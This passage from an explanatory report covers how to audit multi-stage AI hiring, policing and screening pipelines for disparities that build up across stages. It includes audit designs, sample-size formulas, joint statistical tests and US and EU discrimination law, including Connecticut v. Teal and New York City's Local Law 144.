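Raising the threshold from 40 to 45 moves the estimated ratio to between 3 and 73. At 50 and above, the ratio can't be calculated because no white volunteer had a false alert. But fewer people are harmed at higher thresholds. Going from 40 to 55 removes 92% of false alerts for Black passers-by and lowers the rate of correct alerts by about 6 percentage points for both groups. A police force that wanted to reduce harm would choose the higher threshold, even though the disparity might look worse as a ratio.

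Even this wide range doesn't account for chance. At threshold 40, the rate for white people comes from about five false alerts among 168 volunteers. If there had been ten, every figure in the estimate would halve, and the low end would be close to 1. The data suggest that false alerts affect Black people more often, but they can't show by how much in any real deployment. To find out, a police force would have to record the watchlist's make-up, the group of each person wrongly matched and what the officers did next.

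### Military decision support

Press investigations have described similar chains in war. Frenkel (2024) reported in the *New York Times* article *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* that Israeli forces were using technology from Corsight, whose live system the National Physical Laboratory later tested. An intelligence officer told the newspaper that the technology had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants.

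Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), published by the Israeli magazine *+972*, investigated a system that scores people instead of matching faces. Six Israeli intelligence officers claimed that the system had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

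If the officers' account is right, the human check would have removed women whom the system had marked by mistake but not men, so almost all the remaining errors would have involved men. An overall error rate of 10% can't show this, or whether errors were more common for some ages or neighbourhoods. No armed force appears to have published error rates by group for any stage of such a system. The police figures can't substitute for them, because the images, the databases and the consequences of an error are all different.

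## Which audits catch harm that builds up across stages

The estimate for live face recognition ranged from about 2 to 58 because no public dataset follows the same people from the camera to the stop. Auditors can avoid such a wide spread by choosing an audit design before anyone collects the data. The five main designs each need different data and miss different kinds of harm.

### Five designs

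An isolated test needs only one component and a set of cases, so a vendor can run it before selling the product. Such tests can be very large. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The two candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a white name. This kind of test measures bias precisely at one screening step but doesn't show what later stages do with the result.

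Tests of individual stages are also easy to get around. Dwork and colleagues describe a company that forms teams in which almost every minority employee has a more talented majority colleague, then promotes the best person on each team. The company can hire both groups at the same rate, and its promotion rule ignores group membership, so hiring and promotion would both pass if tested separately.

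Stage ratios require counts of the people in each group who actually reached and passed each stage. They would flag this company, because minority employees would rarely win promotion. But they can't separate a stage's own bias from differences in who reached it.

In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) audited an AI agent that answers questions about chest X-rays by calling other tools. Its overall accuracy typically differed by two or three percentage points between men and women, or between younger and older patients. On questions where the agent had used a tool that outlines parts of the image, the gap was as high as 50 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that overall results can't predict disparities inside the process. But the agent chose when to use the tool, so it may have used it on harder questions for one group. The 50-point gap is also the largest of many comparisons, and some large gaps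 will appear by chance.

An end-to-end comparison requires only each entrant's group and final outcome. It measures the total disparity correctly however the stages interact, which is why Madigan and colleagues recommend evaluating systems of AI agents as a whole. However, it can't show which stage caused a problem, and it misses disparities that cancel out or affect only some cases. In Barcelona, hiring looked balanced between men and women overall, but Galdón-Clavell found that the agency shortlisted women for full-time jobs at 0.76 times the rate for men.

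Auditors can also send paired cases through the whole pipeline, if they can run it on invented or edited files. *Disparity Laundering* did this with 120 real emergency-department cases and teams of five AI agents, changing only the patient's stated race. In all 20 combinations of model and team structure, the final decisions gave Black patients slightly more urgent care on average. The largest gap was 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale.

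The paper argues that audits of individual models can't certify a team's decision. Its results on race are weak support for this, because paired tests of the single models had already revealed a bias in the same direction. The results on sex are stronger support, because some teams showed a bias during deliberation that no single-model test had detected and that their final output did not reveal. A paired test should therefore record what happens at every stage as well as at the end.

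Paired tests leave out any disadvantage people carry from earlier discrimination, such as a thinner résumé. Names are also an imprecise signal. When Morla and colleagues checked how their test names came across, impressions of social class closely followed race.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) goes beyond single-stage tests by sending synthetic résumés through one model that structures the text and another that ranks the candidates. In a pipeline that drops cases, the auditor has to count every pair of versions of a case. Keeping only the pairs in which both versions passed the first stage would exclude those in which one passed and the other didn't, which are the pairs the first stage treated differently.

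The last design, rerunning cases with one stage replaced, needs the stored inputs, the exact model versions and a suitable replacement. It is the best way to find amplification and to attribute a disparity to a stage. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), which describes a system of eight AI agents, explains that logs alone are not enough because each agent works from the previous one's output, so a good or bad result can't be traced to any one of them. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) offers software that reruns an agent's task with one step regenerated and measures how the outcomes change, but no software can rerun a human reviewer.

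The table shows which failures each design catches.

| Failure | Isolated tests | Stage ratios | End-to-end comparison | Paired cases | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small disparities in one direction | Partly | Yes, if combined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disparities that offset each other | Partly | Yes | No | If logged by stage | Yes |
| Survivors who differ between groups | Misses them | Misled by them | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
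| Amplification | No | Partly | In the total only | Yes | Yes |
| Early burdens later reversed | Partly | Yes | No | If logged by stage | If logged by stage |
| People who never enter | No | No | No | No | No |

"Partly" means the audit design gives a clue but not the full answer. Testing a stage in isolation can show that it is biased, but not how many real people the bias affects or whether another stage cancels it. Stage ratios show amplification as a larger disparity at the later stage, but they don't show that an earlier stage caused it.

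None of the audit designs can detect people who never enter the pipeline. To detect their absence, an auditor needs an outside benchmark, like the labour-force figures used to show that over-55s were missing in Barcelona.

### How many people an audit needs

An audit with too few cases will usually find no significant disparity, whether or not there is one. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning the number. For two groups of equal size with pass rates p and q, it becomes

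people per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The significance level is 5%, so the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. The power is 80%, so the test detects a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time.

In the running example, each of three stages passes 45% of group A and 50% of group B.

| Comparison | Pass rates, A and B | People needed per group at that point | Entrants needed, A | Entrants needed, B |
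|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 45%, 50% | 1,560 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| Stage 2 | 45%, 50% | 1,560 | 3,500 | 3,100 |
| Stage 3 | 45%, 50% | 1,560 | 7,700 | 6,200 |
| Whole pipeline | 9.1%, 12.5% | 1,310 | 1,310 | 1,310 |

Testing the third stage takes about five or six times as many entrants as testing the whole pipeline, because most people have left before it. The whole pipeline needs fewer because the ratio between the groups grows across the stages and enough people still get through.

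That advantage doesn't last in longer pipelines. With the same pass rates, an audit needs about 1,210 entrants per group after two stages, 1,660 after four and 25,500 after ten. Auditors of a long or very selective pipeline may therefore benefit from comparing how many of the original entrants remain after each stage, not only at the end.

Detecting a disparity is also much easier than measuring it. An approximate 95% interval for the end-to-end ratio comes from

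s = √[(1 − p) ÷ number who passed in A + (1 − q) ÷ number who passed in B]

The auditor divides the ratio by e^(1.96s) to get the lower limit and multiplies it by e^(1.96s) to get the upper limit. With 1,310 entrants per group, the expected ratio of 0.73 has an interval from 0.58 to 0.91, which shows a disparity but leaves open whether the pipeline meets the four-fifths rule. With 10,000 entrants per group, the interval is 0.67 to 0.79. The auditor would need about 15,400 entrants per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is below 0.8.

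Several common complications push the numbers up further:

- If group A makes up only 10% of entrants, the end-to-end test needs about 6,500 people in total, compared with 2,630 when the groups are equal.
- If the auditor wants to show that the gap at stage 1 exceeds a tolerance of 2 percentage points, and not just zero, the test needs about 4,340 people per group.
- If only a fifth of entrants are qualified and the auditor compares only qualified people, the test needs roughly five times as many entrants.

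Testing paired cases takes fewer runs because each case serves as its own comparison. Suppose the pipeline passes 12.5% of cases in one version and 9.1% in the other. If the two versions get different results in 8% of pairs, about 545 pairs are enough to detect the gap. If randomness in the models raises that to 15%, the auditor needs about 1,020.

Singh and colleagues point out that the usual test suits an outside auditor who wants to show a system is unfair. A company that wants to show its system is fair should reverse the burden of proof and test whether the data rule out a gap larger than the tolerance. Otherwise, it could pass by collecting too little data to detect a gap.

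Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, ran into this problem when they audited software that flags harmful TikTok videos. Only safe clips can be wrongly flagged, and just 200 of their 790 clips were safe. The software wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 safe clips in which it had detected no language (17%) and 4 of the 46 in English (9%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

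Earlier in the pipeline, Subasi and Chudziak could use all the clips. The software reads only a fixed amount of text from each clip, and it splits Vietnamese words into more pieces than English ones. A typical Vietnamese clip therefore kept 57% of its text and a typical English clip kept 76%, a significant difference. The researchers rightly warn that the result for final decisions doesn't prove fairness, since the early disparity may have faded or persisted undetected.

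But the two results compare different groups with English clips. The decision result covers clips with no detected language, while the text result covers Vietnamese clips. The rates of wrongly flagged Vietnamese and English clips differed by only about 1 percentage point. Raising the text limit, retraining the software and comparing its decisions with the earlier ones would show whether the lost text matters.

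### Weak results that add up to a clear one

Even with a reasonable sample, every stage can look fair by itself when the whole pipeline clearly isn't. Suppose 1,000 people from each group enter a six-stage pipeline that passes about 88% of group A and 90% of group B at each stage. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the stage treated both groups alike, and a difference counts as significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

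| Stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | p-value for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 880 | 900 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 774 | 810 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 681 | 729 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 600 | 656 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 528 | 590 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 464 | 531 | 0.26 |

None of the six stages shows a significant difference on its own, but the end-to-end difference between 464 and 531 has a p-value of 0.003. Six small differences in the same direction are unlikely to be a coincidence, but testing each stage separately doesn't take into account that the differences share a direction.

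Correcting for multiple tests makes this worse. Subasi and Chudziak used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The correction guards against false alarms when an auditor wants to identify the stage at fault. Here it would raise the smallest p-value from 0.15 to 0.92.

To test the stages jointly, an auditor can divide each stage's difference by its standard error to get a z-score, then add the scores and divide the sum by the square root of the number of stages. The scores here are 1.43, 1.38, 1.28, 1.13, 1.10 and 1.13, where a positive score means the stage favours group B. The combined score is 3.04, which has a p-value of 0.002. This method works because, if no stage treats the groups differently, the result at one stage doesn't help predict the result at the next. Medical researchers use much the same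 method, the log-rank test, to compare how long two groups of patients survive.

Adding the scores misses disparities that offset each other, since scores of 3 and −3 add up to zero. To catch these, the auditor can add the squares of the scores and compare the total with a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom per stage. Scores of 3 and −3 then give a p-value of about 0.0001. But the sum of squares ignores direction, so it misses the disparity in the six-stage example, with a p-value of 0.15. Before looking at the data, an auditor should plan to run both tests.

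Both tests compare raw pass rates, so differences among the people who passed earlier stages can still distort the results. If the auditor has a reliable measure of quality, it is better to calculate the scores among people of similar quality and then combine those scores.

### A minimum audit

An adequate audit of a pipeline needs at least these four things:

1. **A shared identifier.** Each case gets a number at entry and keeps it through every stage. Someone who applies for several jobs also needs a personal number, because ten applications from one person are not ten independent pieces of evidence.
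2. **A log of every hand-off.** The operator records what each stage received, what it passed on, any score or written reason, the time and the model version. The log has to include rejected cases.
3. **An end-to-end ratio with an interval.** The auditor calculates this from everyone who entered and publishes the underlying counts.
4. **Stage ratios.** The auditor calculates these for the people who reached each stage, tests them jointly and uses them to decide where to look for the cause.

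The auditor starts with the end-to-end ratio because it needs less data in a short pipeline and shows whether the overall disparity is large enough to matter. The auditor still needs stage ratios even when that ratio looks fair, in case disparities at different stages offset each other or people suffered early burdens that a later stage reversed. Paired cases and reruns can then test the suspected cause.

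Publishing counts alongside percentages also helps readers catch mistakes. Galdón-Clavell reports that the Barcelona agency forwarded 0.077% of candidates from outside the EU to employers, and that there were 242 such candidates. But 0.077% of 242 is about a fifth of one person, so the two figures can't describe the same set of records.

Official guidance increasingly asks for "end-to-end" audits, but often means something other than checking for harm that builds up across stages. *Statement 4*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, requires agencies to provide end-to-end auditability, which it defines as the ability to trace and inspect decisions and processes across a system's life cycle. The EDPB's *AI Auditing* (2024), a checklist from the EU's data protection board, calls its approach end-to-end because it considers the people and organisations around a system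 as well as the technology. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) similarly urges auditors to look beyond the machine-learning pipeline to human and institutional sources of bias.

This broad view is useful, particularly for finding people who never enter the pipeline. But an organisation could document a system's whole life cycle without calculating how many people from each group got through the pipeline, so anyone commissioning an audit should explicitly ask for the end-to-end ratio.

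### When different companies own the stages

If three vendors each supply one stage of the running example, each can truthfully report a ratio of 0.90, and none of them is responsible for the combined ratio of 0.73. The organisation that uses the pipeline should take responsibility for the combined ratio, because it is usually the only one that can measure it.

An organisation may not need to see inside its vendors' models to audit for harm that builds up across stages. If each vendor's output returns to the organisation before going to the next stage, the organisation can log the hand-offs itself. It can also keep the group membership data and match it to the results by case number, so no vendor has to see that data. If the components pass cases directly to one another, the contracts have to require shared case numbers and logs.

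A search platform is harder to audit because it returns only the people it selects. In Barcelona, TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by age and sex, but the agency kept no record of which filters they used. The vendor also did not share its matching method or any fairness tests it had run. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies require access to documentation, test results and operational data before they buy. For a search platform, the most useful addition would be a count of everyone eligible for each search, broken down by group.

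More detailed outputs can also reduce the number of cases an audit needs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tested audits in which the auditor checks the evidence as it arrives and stops once there is enough. For one model, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions needed 2,349 cases on average, while one who saw the model's raw numerical outputs needed 708. But the raw outputs are only a proxy for decisions, so an auditor should still confirm the result on the decisions.

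### Missing group data

In Barcelona, 24% of records lacked gender. If gender is missing at random, the auditor needs about a third more records. The problem is more serious if people who drop out are less likely to have their group recorded than people who succeed.

Suppose that, in the running example, group membership is recorded for everyone except 24% of the group A members who drop out. Group A's apparent pass rate then rises from 9.1% to 11.7%, and the end-to-end ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.93, so a serious disparity almost disappears because of missing records.

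Collecting group data at entry, before anyone knows the outcome, avoids this problem. When that isn't possible, the auditor should report people with no recorded group as a separate category, as Subasi and Chudziak did for clips with no detected language. The auditor can also calculate the ratio under the most and least favourable assumptions about which groups those people belong to.

Guessing people's groups from their names or faces introduces errors that usually make disparities look smaller. If the two groups are the same size and the guesses put a random 10% of each into the other, the measured ratio in the running example rises from 0.73 to 0.78.

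### Systems that change

An audit describes the system only as it was when the data were collected. The gender gap in shortlisting that Galdón-Clavell found in Barcelona narrowed between 2017 and 2022, although there was no record of anyone deliberately changing the process. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to about 9%. If men's and women's rates were equally far from those averages, the ratio between them rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so the gap narrowed in relative as well as absolute terms, and the process would have failed the four-fifths rule in 2017 and passed it in 2022. The data can't show whether shortlisting became fairer or the applicants changed.

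Software can change much faster. If a pipeline receives 500 people from each group a month and a vendor updates its model monthly, no version will process the 1,310 people per group that an end-to-end test needs. Pooling results across versions gives an average that may not describe any of them. A stored set of paired cases is more practical, because the operator can run several hundred pairs through the whole pipeline after each update. The operator should do this even if only one component has changed, since a new summariser changes what every later stage receives.

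Frequent checks raise the risk of false alarms. If an auditor tests a fair pipeline on new data every month at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Sequential tests can keep the overall false-alarm rate at a chosen level across repeated checks.

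## What discrimination law tests, the stage or the final result

US employment law tests both the individual stages and the final result. Federal agencies have traditionally looked first at the result of the whole hiring process, but courts let a rejected applicant challenge a single stage, even if the overall result is fair.

Both approaches concern *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral, such as an exam, disadvantages one group, whatever the employer intended. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is related to the job, so a low ratio is only the start of a legal inquiry.

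### The whole process first

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, an employer first checks the total selection process for each job. If one group's selection rate is substantially lower, the process has an "adverse impact", and the employer should then evaluate each component. If the total process has no adverse impact, the agencies usually won't ask about the components or take action over them. Exceptions include requirements, such as a minimum height, that courts have already found unrelated to similar jobs.

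*Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of questions and answers from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), defines the total selection process as the combined effect of every step leading to the final decision. If there are several routes to the job, the total includes all of them. This is close to an end-to-end ratio, but it excludes anyone who withdraws voluntarily.

That exception can matter a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and a long automated assessment leads 300 people from group A and 100 from group B to give up. The employer hires 140 of the remaining 700 in group A and 180 of the 900 in group B. Both rates are 20%, so the official ratio is 1.00, but the ratio based on everyone who applied is 0.78. The employer may have to justify a standard that discourages one group disproportionately, but the usual calculation won't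 reveal the problem.

### When every stage passes but the whole fails

In the running example, each of three stages has a ratio of 0.90, and the whole pipeline has a ratio of 0.73. The pipeline fails the four-fifths rule, so the employer has to examine the stages, each of which passes. Under the Guidelines, an employer needs evidence that a component is job-related only if that component itself has an adverse impact. An employer who applied the four-fifths rule mechanically would therefore find an adverse impact overall but no stage to justify.

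Under the Guidelines, a difference small enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. In one of the EEOC's examples, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. Hispanic people pass at 0.94 times the rate of non-Hispanic white people, but the agencies would still find an adverse impact because Hispanic people are 2.5 times as likely to be disqualified.

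This helps less in the running example. If 1,000 people from each group entered, only the first stage's difference would be statistically significant, although all three stages disadvantage group A equally. With 10,000 from each group, all three differences would be significant, but someone would still have to argue that they matter in practice. Group A is only 1.1 times as likely to be rejected at the first stage, so the best argument there would be how much the stage contributes to the total disparity.

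Late stages also tend to involve few people, and the agencies disregard a difference that one hire could reverse. If an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio of the Black hiring rate to the white rate is 0.75. Hiring one more Black applicant instead of a white one would give Black applicants the higher rate.

Since Congress amended Title VII in 1991, a plaintiff has generally had to show which practice caused the disparity. If the plaintiff can show that the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A company that logs every hand-off in an AI pipeline makes its stages easier to separate, so a plaintiff may be unable to challenge the pipeline as a whole. But keeping no data is risky, because under the Guidelines agencies may then infer an adverse impact if the employer also employs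 too few people from a group compared with the relevant labour market.

### When a stage fails but the whole passes

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) dealt with the reverse case. A Connecticut state agency required employees to pass a written exam to be considered for permanent supervisor jobs. Four Black employees who had done the job provisionally for almost two years failed the exam and sued. About a month before the trial, the state promoted people from the list of those who had passed, using what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, a description the state disputed.

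| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed the exam | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the exam | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The exam failed the four-fifths rule, even though the state had apparently set the pass mark at 65, below the average score of 70.4, to reduce the disparity. But by the end of the promotion process, Black candidates were 1.7 times as likely as white candidates to be promoted. Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

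The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Title VII forbids employers to classify employees in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race, so the majority held that it protects each individual, not just the group as a whole. Promoting 11 other Black candidates did not help the 22 who had failed the exam. If Black candidates had failed at the white rate, only about 10 would have failed. The dissenting justices argued that a disparate impact claim is by nature about groups, so the group's final result should decide it.

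Under the decision, Connecticut could still win by showing that the exam measured skills that supervisors need, but it could not defend the exam by pointing to its promotions. The decision is consistent with the Guidelines. The EEOC explains that the bottom-line approach is a policy about where agencies spend their limited enforcement resources, not a rule of law, and that it doesn't apply when the EEOC processes an individual's complaint.

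The same reasoning would apply to a résumé-screening model with a ratio of 0.68, even if recruiters later favoured the disadvantaged group enough to balance the hires. It is less clear how far the reasoning extends to a chain in which an early model rejects nobody but assigns scores that a later stage relies on. The exam in *Teal* was a pass-or-fail barrier, so it was easy to identify the people it excluded.

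### What New York City makes auditors calculate

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out two calculations:

- **For a tool that selects people,** the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group.
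- **For a tool that scores people,** the auditor finds the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, then divides it by the share in the highest-scoring group.

The calculation for scores can miss a disparity at a strict cut-off. If a tool lowers every score in one of two equal-sized groups by 0.1 standard deviations, as in an earlier example, the ratio in the audit would be about 0.92. An employer who used the same scores to pick the top 1% would have a ratio of about 0.76.

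The audit New York City requires covers a tool, not the whole hiring process. The law applies to screening at any point in hiring, including early filters, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). But the auditor does not have to measure what human interviewers do afterwards or how several tools combine.

The rule's wording could also allow a broader calculation, because it suggests dividing the number of people who move forward by the number who *applied for the position*. For a tool at the third stage of the running example, this literal reading gives 0.73, the ratio since entry, while counting only the people the tool assessed gives 0.90. Readers of a published audit should check which number the auditor used.

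The law doesn't cover software that searches a résumé bank for people who haven't applied for a specific job, so a search like the one in Barcelona could escape an audit. It covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gave equal weight to scores from three models could argue that the law covers none of them.

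Unlike the federal Guidelines, the city also requires auditors to compare combinations of sex and race. In the city's made-up figures for a tool that scores "culture fit", the ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but only 0.33 for Asian women. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so a real auditor would need more data before drawing a conclusion.

Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a poor audit result, although other discrimination laws might. It also allows several employers to pool their data for an audit, even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of jobs.

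### How pooling jobs hides a disparity

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30% and 50% for finance jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two kinds of job, the tool recommends 45% of each group overall. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is then 1.00 overall but 0.60 for finance jobs.

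*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found this problem in data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants using their performance in online games. The data cover about 3.4 million applicants, who submitted 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all jobs combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which easily passes the four-fifths rule.

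The researchers then tested each position separately and found that 10.62% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, or nearly 40,000. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% of positions and 14.74% of applications. The researchers counted a position only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions, so chance is unlikely to explain most of these results.

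If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded, or about 29 of every 100 they sent. Applying the pooled gap of 5.8 percentage points to all positions gives a shortfall of only about 9,000. The two figures use slightly different comparison groups, but better results at other positions appear to have partly hidden the disparity.

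The study may also have missed some affected positions. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had done so. The analysis for Black applicants covered 772 of the 1,746 positions.

The EEOC's guidance allows an employer to assess one test across several jobs if it administers and uses the test in the same way for all of them. That is a weak defence of pooling in this case, because pymetrics trained its models on employees in each client's particular role. Even when pooling test results is appropriate, the Guidelines still call for a check of the overall selection process for each job.

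Pooling jobs averages decisions about different people, so favourable treatment of warehouse applicants can cancel out unfavourable treatment of finance applicants without helping any of them. Following the same people across stages can reveal small disparities that build up. An auditor should therefore calculate an end-to-end ratio for each job. For jobs with few applicants, the auditor can combine the results of separate statistical tests instead of pooling the raw counts.

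The pymetrics data cover only the screening stage. Employers typically reject people whom pymetrics doesn't recommend, but the data don't include whom employers interviewed or hired, or any measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. The results are therefore evidence of adverse impact in screening, not proof of illegal discrimination or an estimate of the disparity in hiring.

### People rejected everywhere

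Disadvantage can also build up across employers that use the same vendor. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found that pymetrics recommended rejecting 10% of people who applied for four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied for ten from all ten. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the average in the data, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would predict in a more careful comparison that used each position's own rejection rate.

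One likely reason is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance can affect many applications. But some applicants may also be less suited to most of the jobs, which would produce the same pattern even without a shared vendor.

To check this, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 83,000 fictitious applications went to 108 large US companies, and found no more blanket rejection than would be expected by chance. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the fictitious applicants were made about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in suitability that real applicants have.

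In a simulation, researchers ran 939 real applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But when applicants were limited to models similar to those they had actually faced, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

A shared vendor can also preserve a disparity between groups that separate decisions would nearly erase. Suppose everyone applies to ten employers, and each employer's screen passes 45% of group A and 50% of group B. If the decisions are independent, 99.7% of group A and 99.9% of group B pass at least one screen. If all ten employers use the same score and cut-off, the figures stay at 45% and 50%. In the earlier three-stage filter, shared scores instead kept the disparity from growing, because people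 had to pass every stage rather than just one.

Discrimination law is poorly suited to this problem because Title VII mainly examines each employer's own practices, and people rejected everywhere may not share a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The researchers recommend that regulators monitor how many employers depend on the same vendor and seek access to vendors' data so they can link one person's results across employers.

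### Federal policy since 2025

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order from the Trump administration led the Justice Department and the EEOC to largely stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. So although the Guidelines describe a whole-process test, employers now face little risk that a federal agency will apply it.

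In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, went further and concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Guidelines, is unconstitutional. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the office also called for stricter proof that a specific policy caused a specific disparity. If courts adopted that standard, a pipeline in which many small disparities add up would be harder to challenge, because no single stage would account for much of the total.

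The opinion does not change the law by itself. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that employers can still face liability for disparate impact under Title VII. Only the Supreme Court or Congress could overturn *Teal*. In July 2026 the EEOC listed repealing the Guidelines among its plans, which National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes as a statement of intent. Repealing them would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule, but not the right to sue under Title VII.

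### California and the European Union

State law still gives employers a reason to test their tools. California's regulations on automated decision systems in employment, which took effect in October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to software that makes or assists employment decisions. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, and how well. The regulations also require employers to keep the related records for four years. They don't set a required end-to-end ratio, but four years of linked records would let an auditor calculate one.

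The European Union's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* explains that the Act classifies as high-risk most AI systems used for recruitment, filtering applications, evaluating candidates or deciding on promotion and dismissal. Providers of these systems must examine their data for bias, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them and retain any logs they control for at least six months.

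None of these duties sets a maximum disparity for a stage or for the whole process. If a hiring pipeline combines systems from three providers, each provider could meet its own obligations without anyone calculating the combined effect. Six months of logs may not be enough for an end-to-end audit, especially if hiring takes months or few people apply.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems, so employers and vendors should check the date in the current version of the Act.

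## Correcting a stage or adding a reviewer

After an audit finds a disparity, the operator can change the stage that causes it or add a reviewer to check decisions before they take effect. Either response can seem to work at the stage where it is made but leave the final result largely unchanged.

### Correcting one stage of a filter

In a pure filter, the end-to-end ratio is the product of the stage ratios, so multiplying any one stage ratio by some factor multiplies the end-to-end ratio by the same factor. In the running example, 10,000 people from each group enter, and each of three stages passes 45% of group A and 50% of group B, so 1,250 members of group B get through. Raising group A's pass rate to 61.7% at any one stage gets 1,250 of its members through too.

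| Stage corrected | Group A after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 2,025 | 911 |
| Stage 1 | 6,173 | 2,778 | 1,250 |
| Stage 2 | 4,500 | 2,778 | 1,250 |
| Stage 3 | 4,500 | 2,025 | 1,250 |

Bower and colleagues found the same for a boost at interview or at hiring. But correcting stage 1 sends 1,673 more people to stage 2, while correcting stage 3 adds no work for the other stages.

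A late correction can fail because no stage can pass more people than reach it. If stage 1 passed only 10% of group A, 1,000 members would remain. Even if every later stage passed all of them, group A would fall short of the 1,250 needed to close the gap. A later stage can close the gap only if the share of group A still in the pipeline is at least as large as group B's final share.

A correction at a later stage can't bring back the people stage 1 wrongly rejected. It helps other members of their group, which is why promoting other Black employees in *Connecticut v. Teal* was no defence to the claims of those who had failed the exam.

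### Corrections that the next stage undoes or doubles

The table also assumes that later stages pass the extra people at the usual rate, but they may not. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) used data on about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies to simulate a rule that puts equal numbers of women and men on each shortlist. In jobs where women were a minority of applicants, they made up 31% of applicants on average, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of the finalists.

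On those averages, the rule made women 2.2 times as likely as men to reach the shortlist. Shortlisted women then advanced at about 0.7 times the rate of shortlisted men, so women's overall chance of advancing was about 1.5 times men's.

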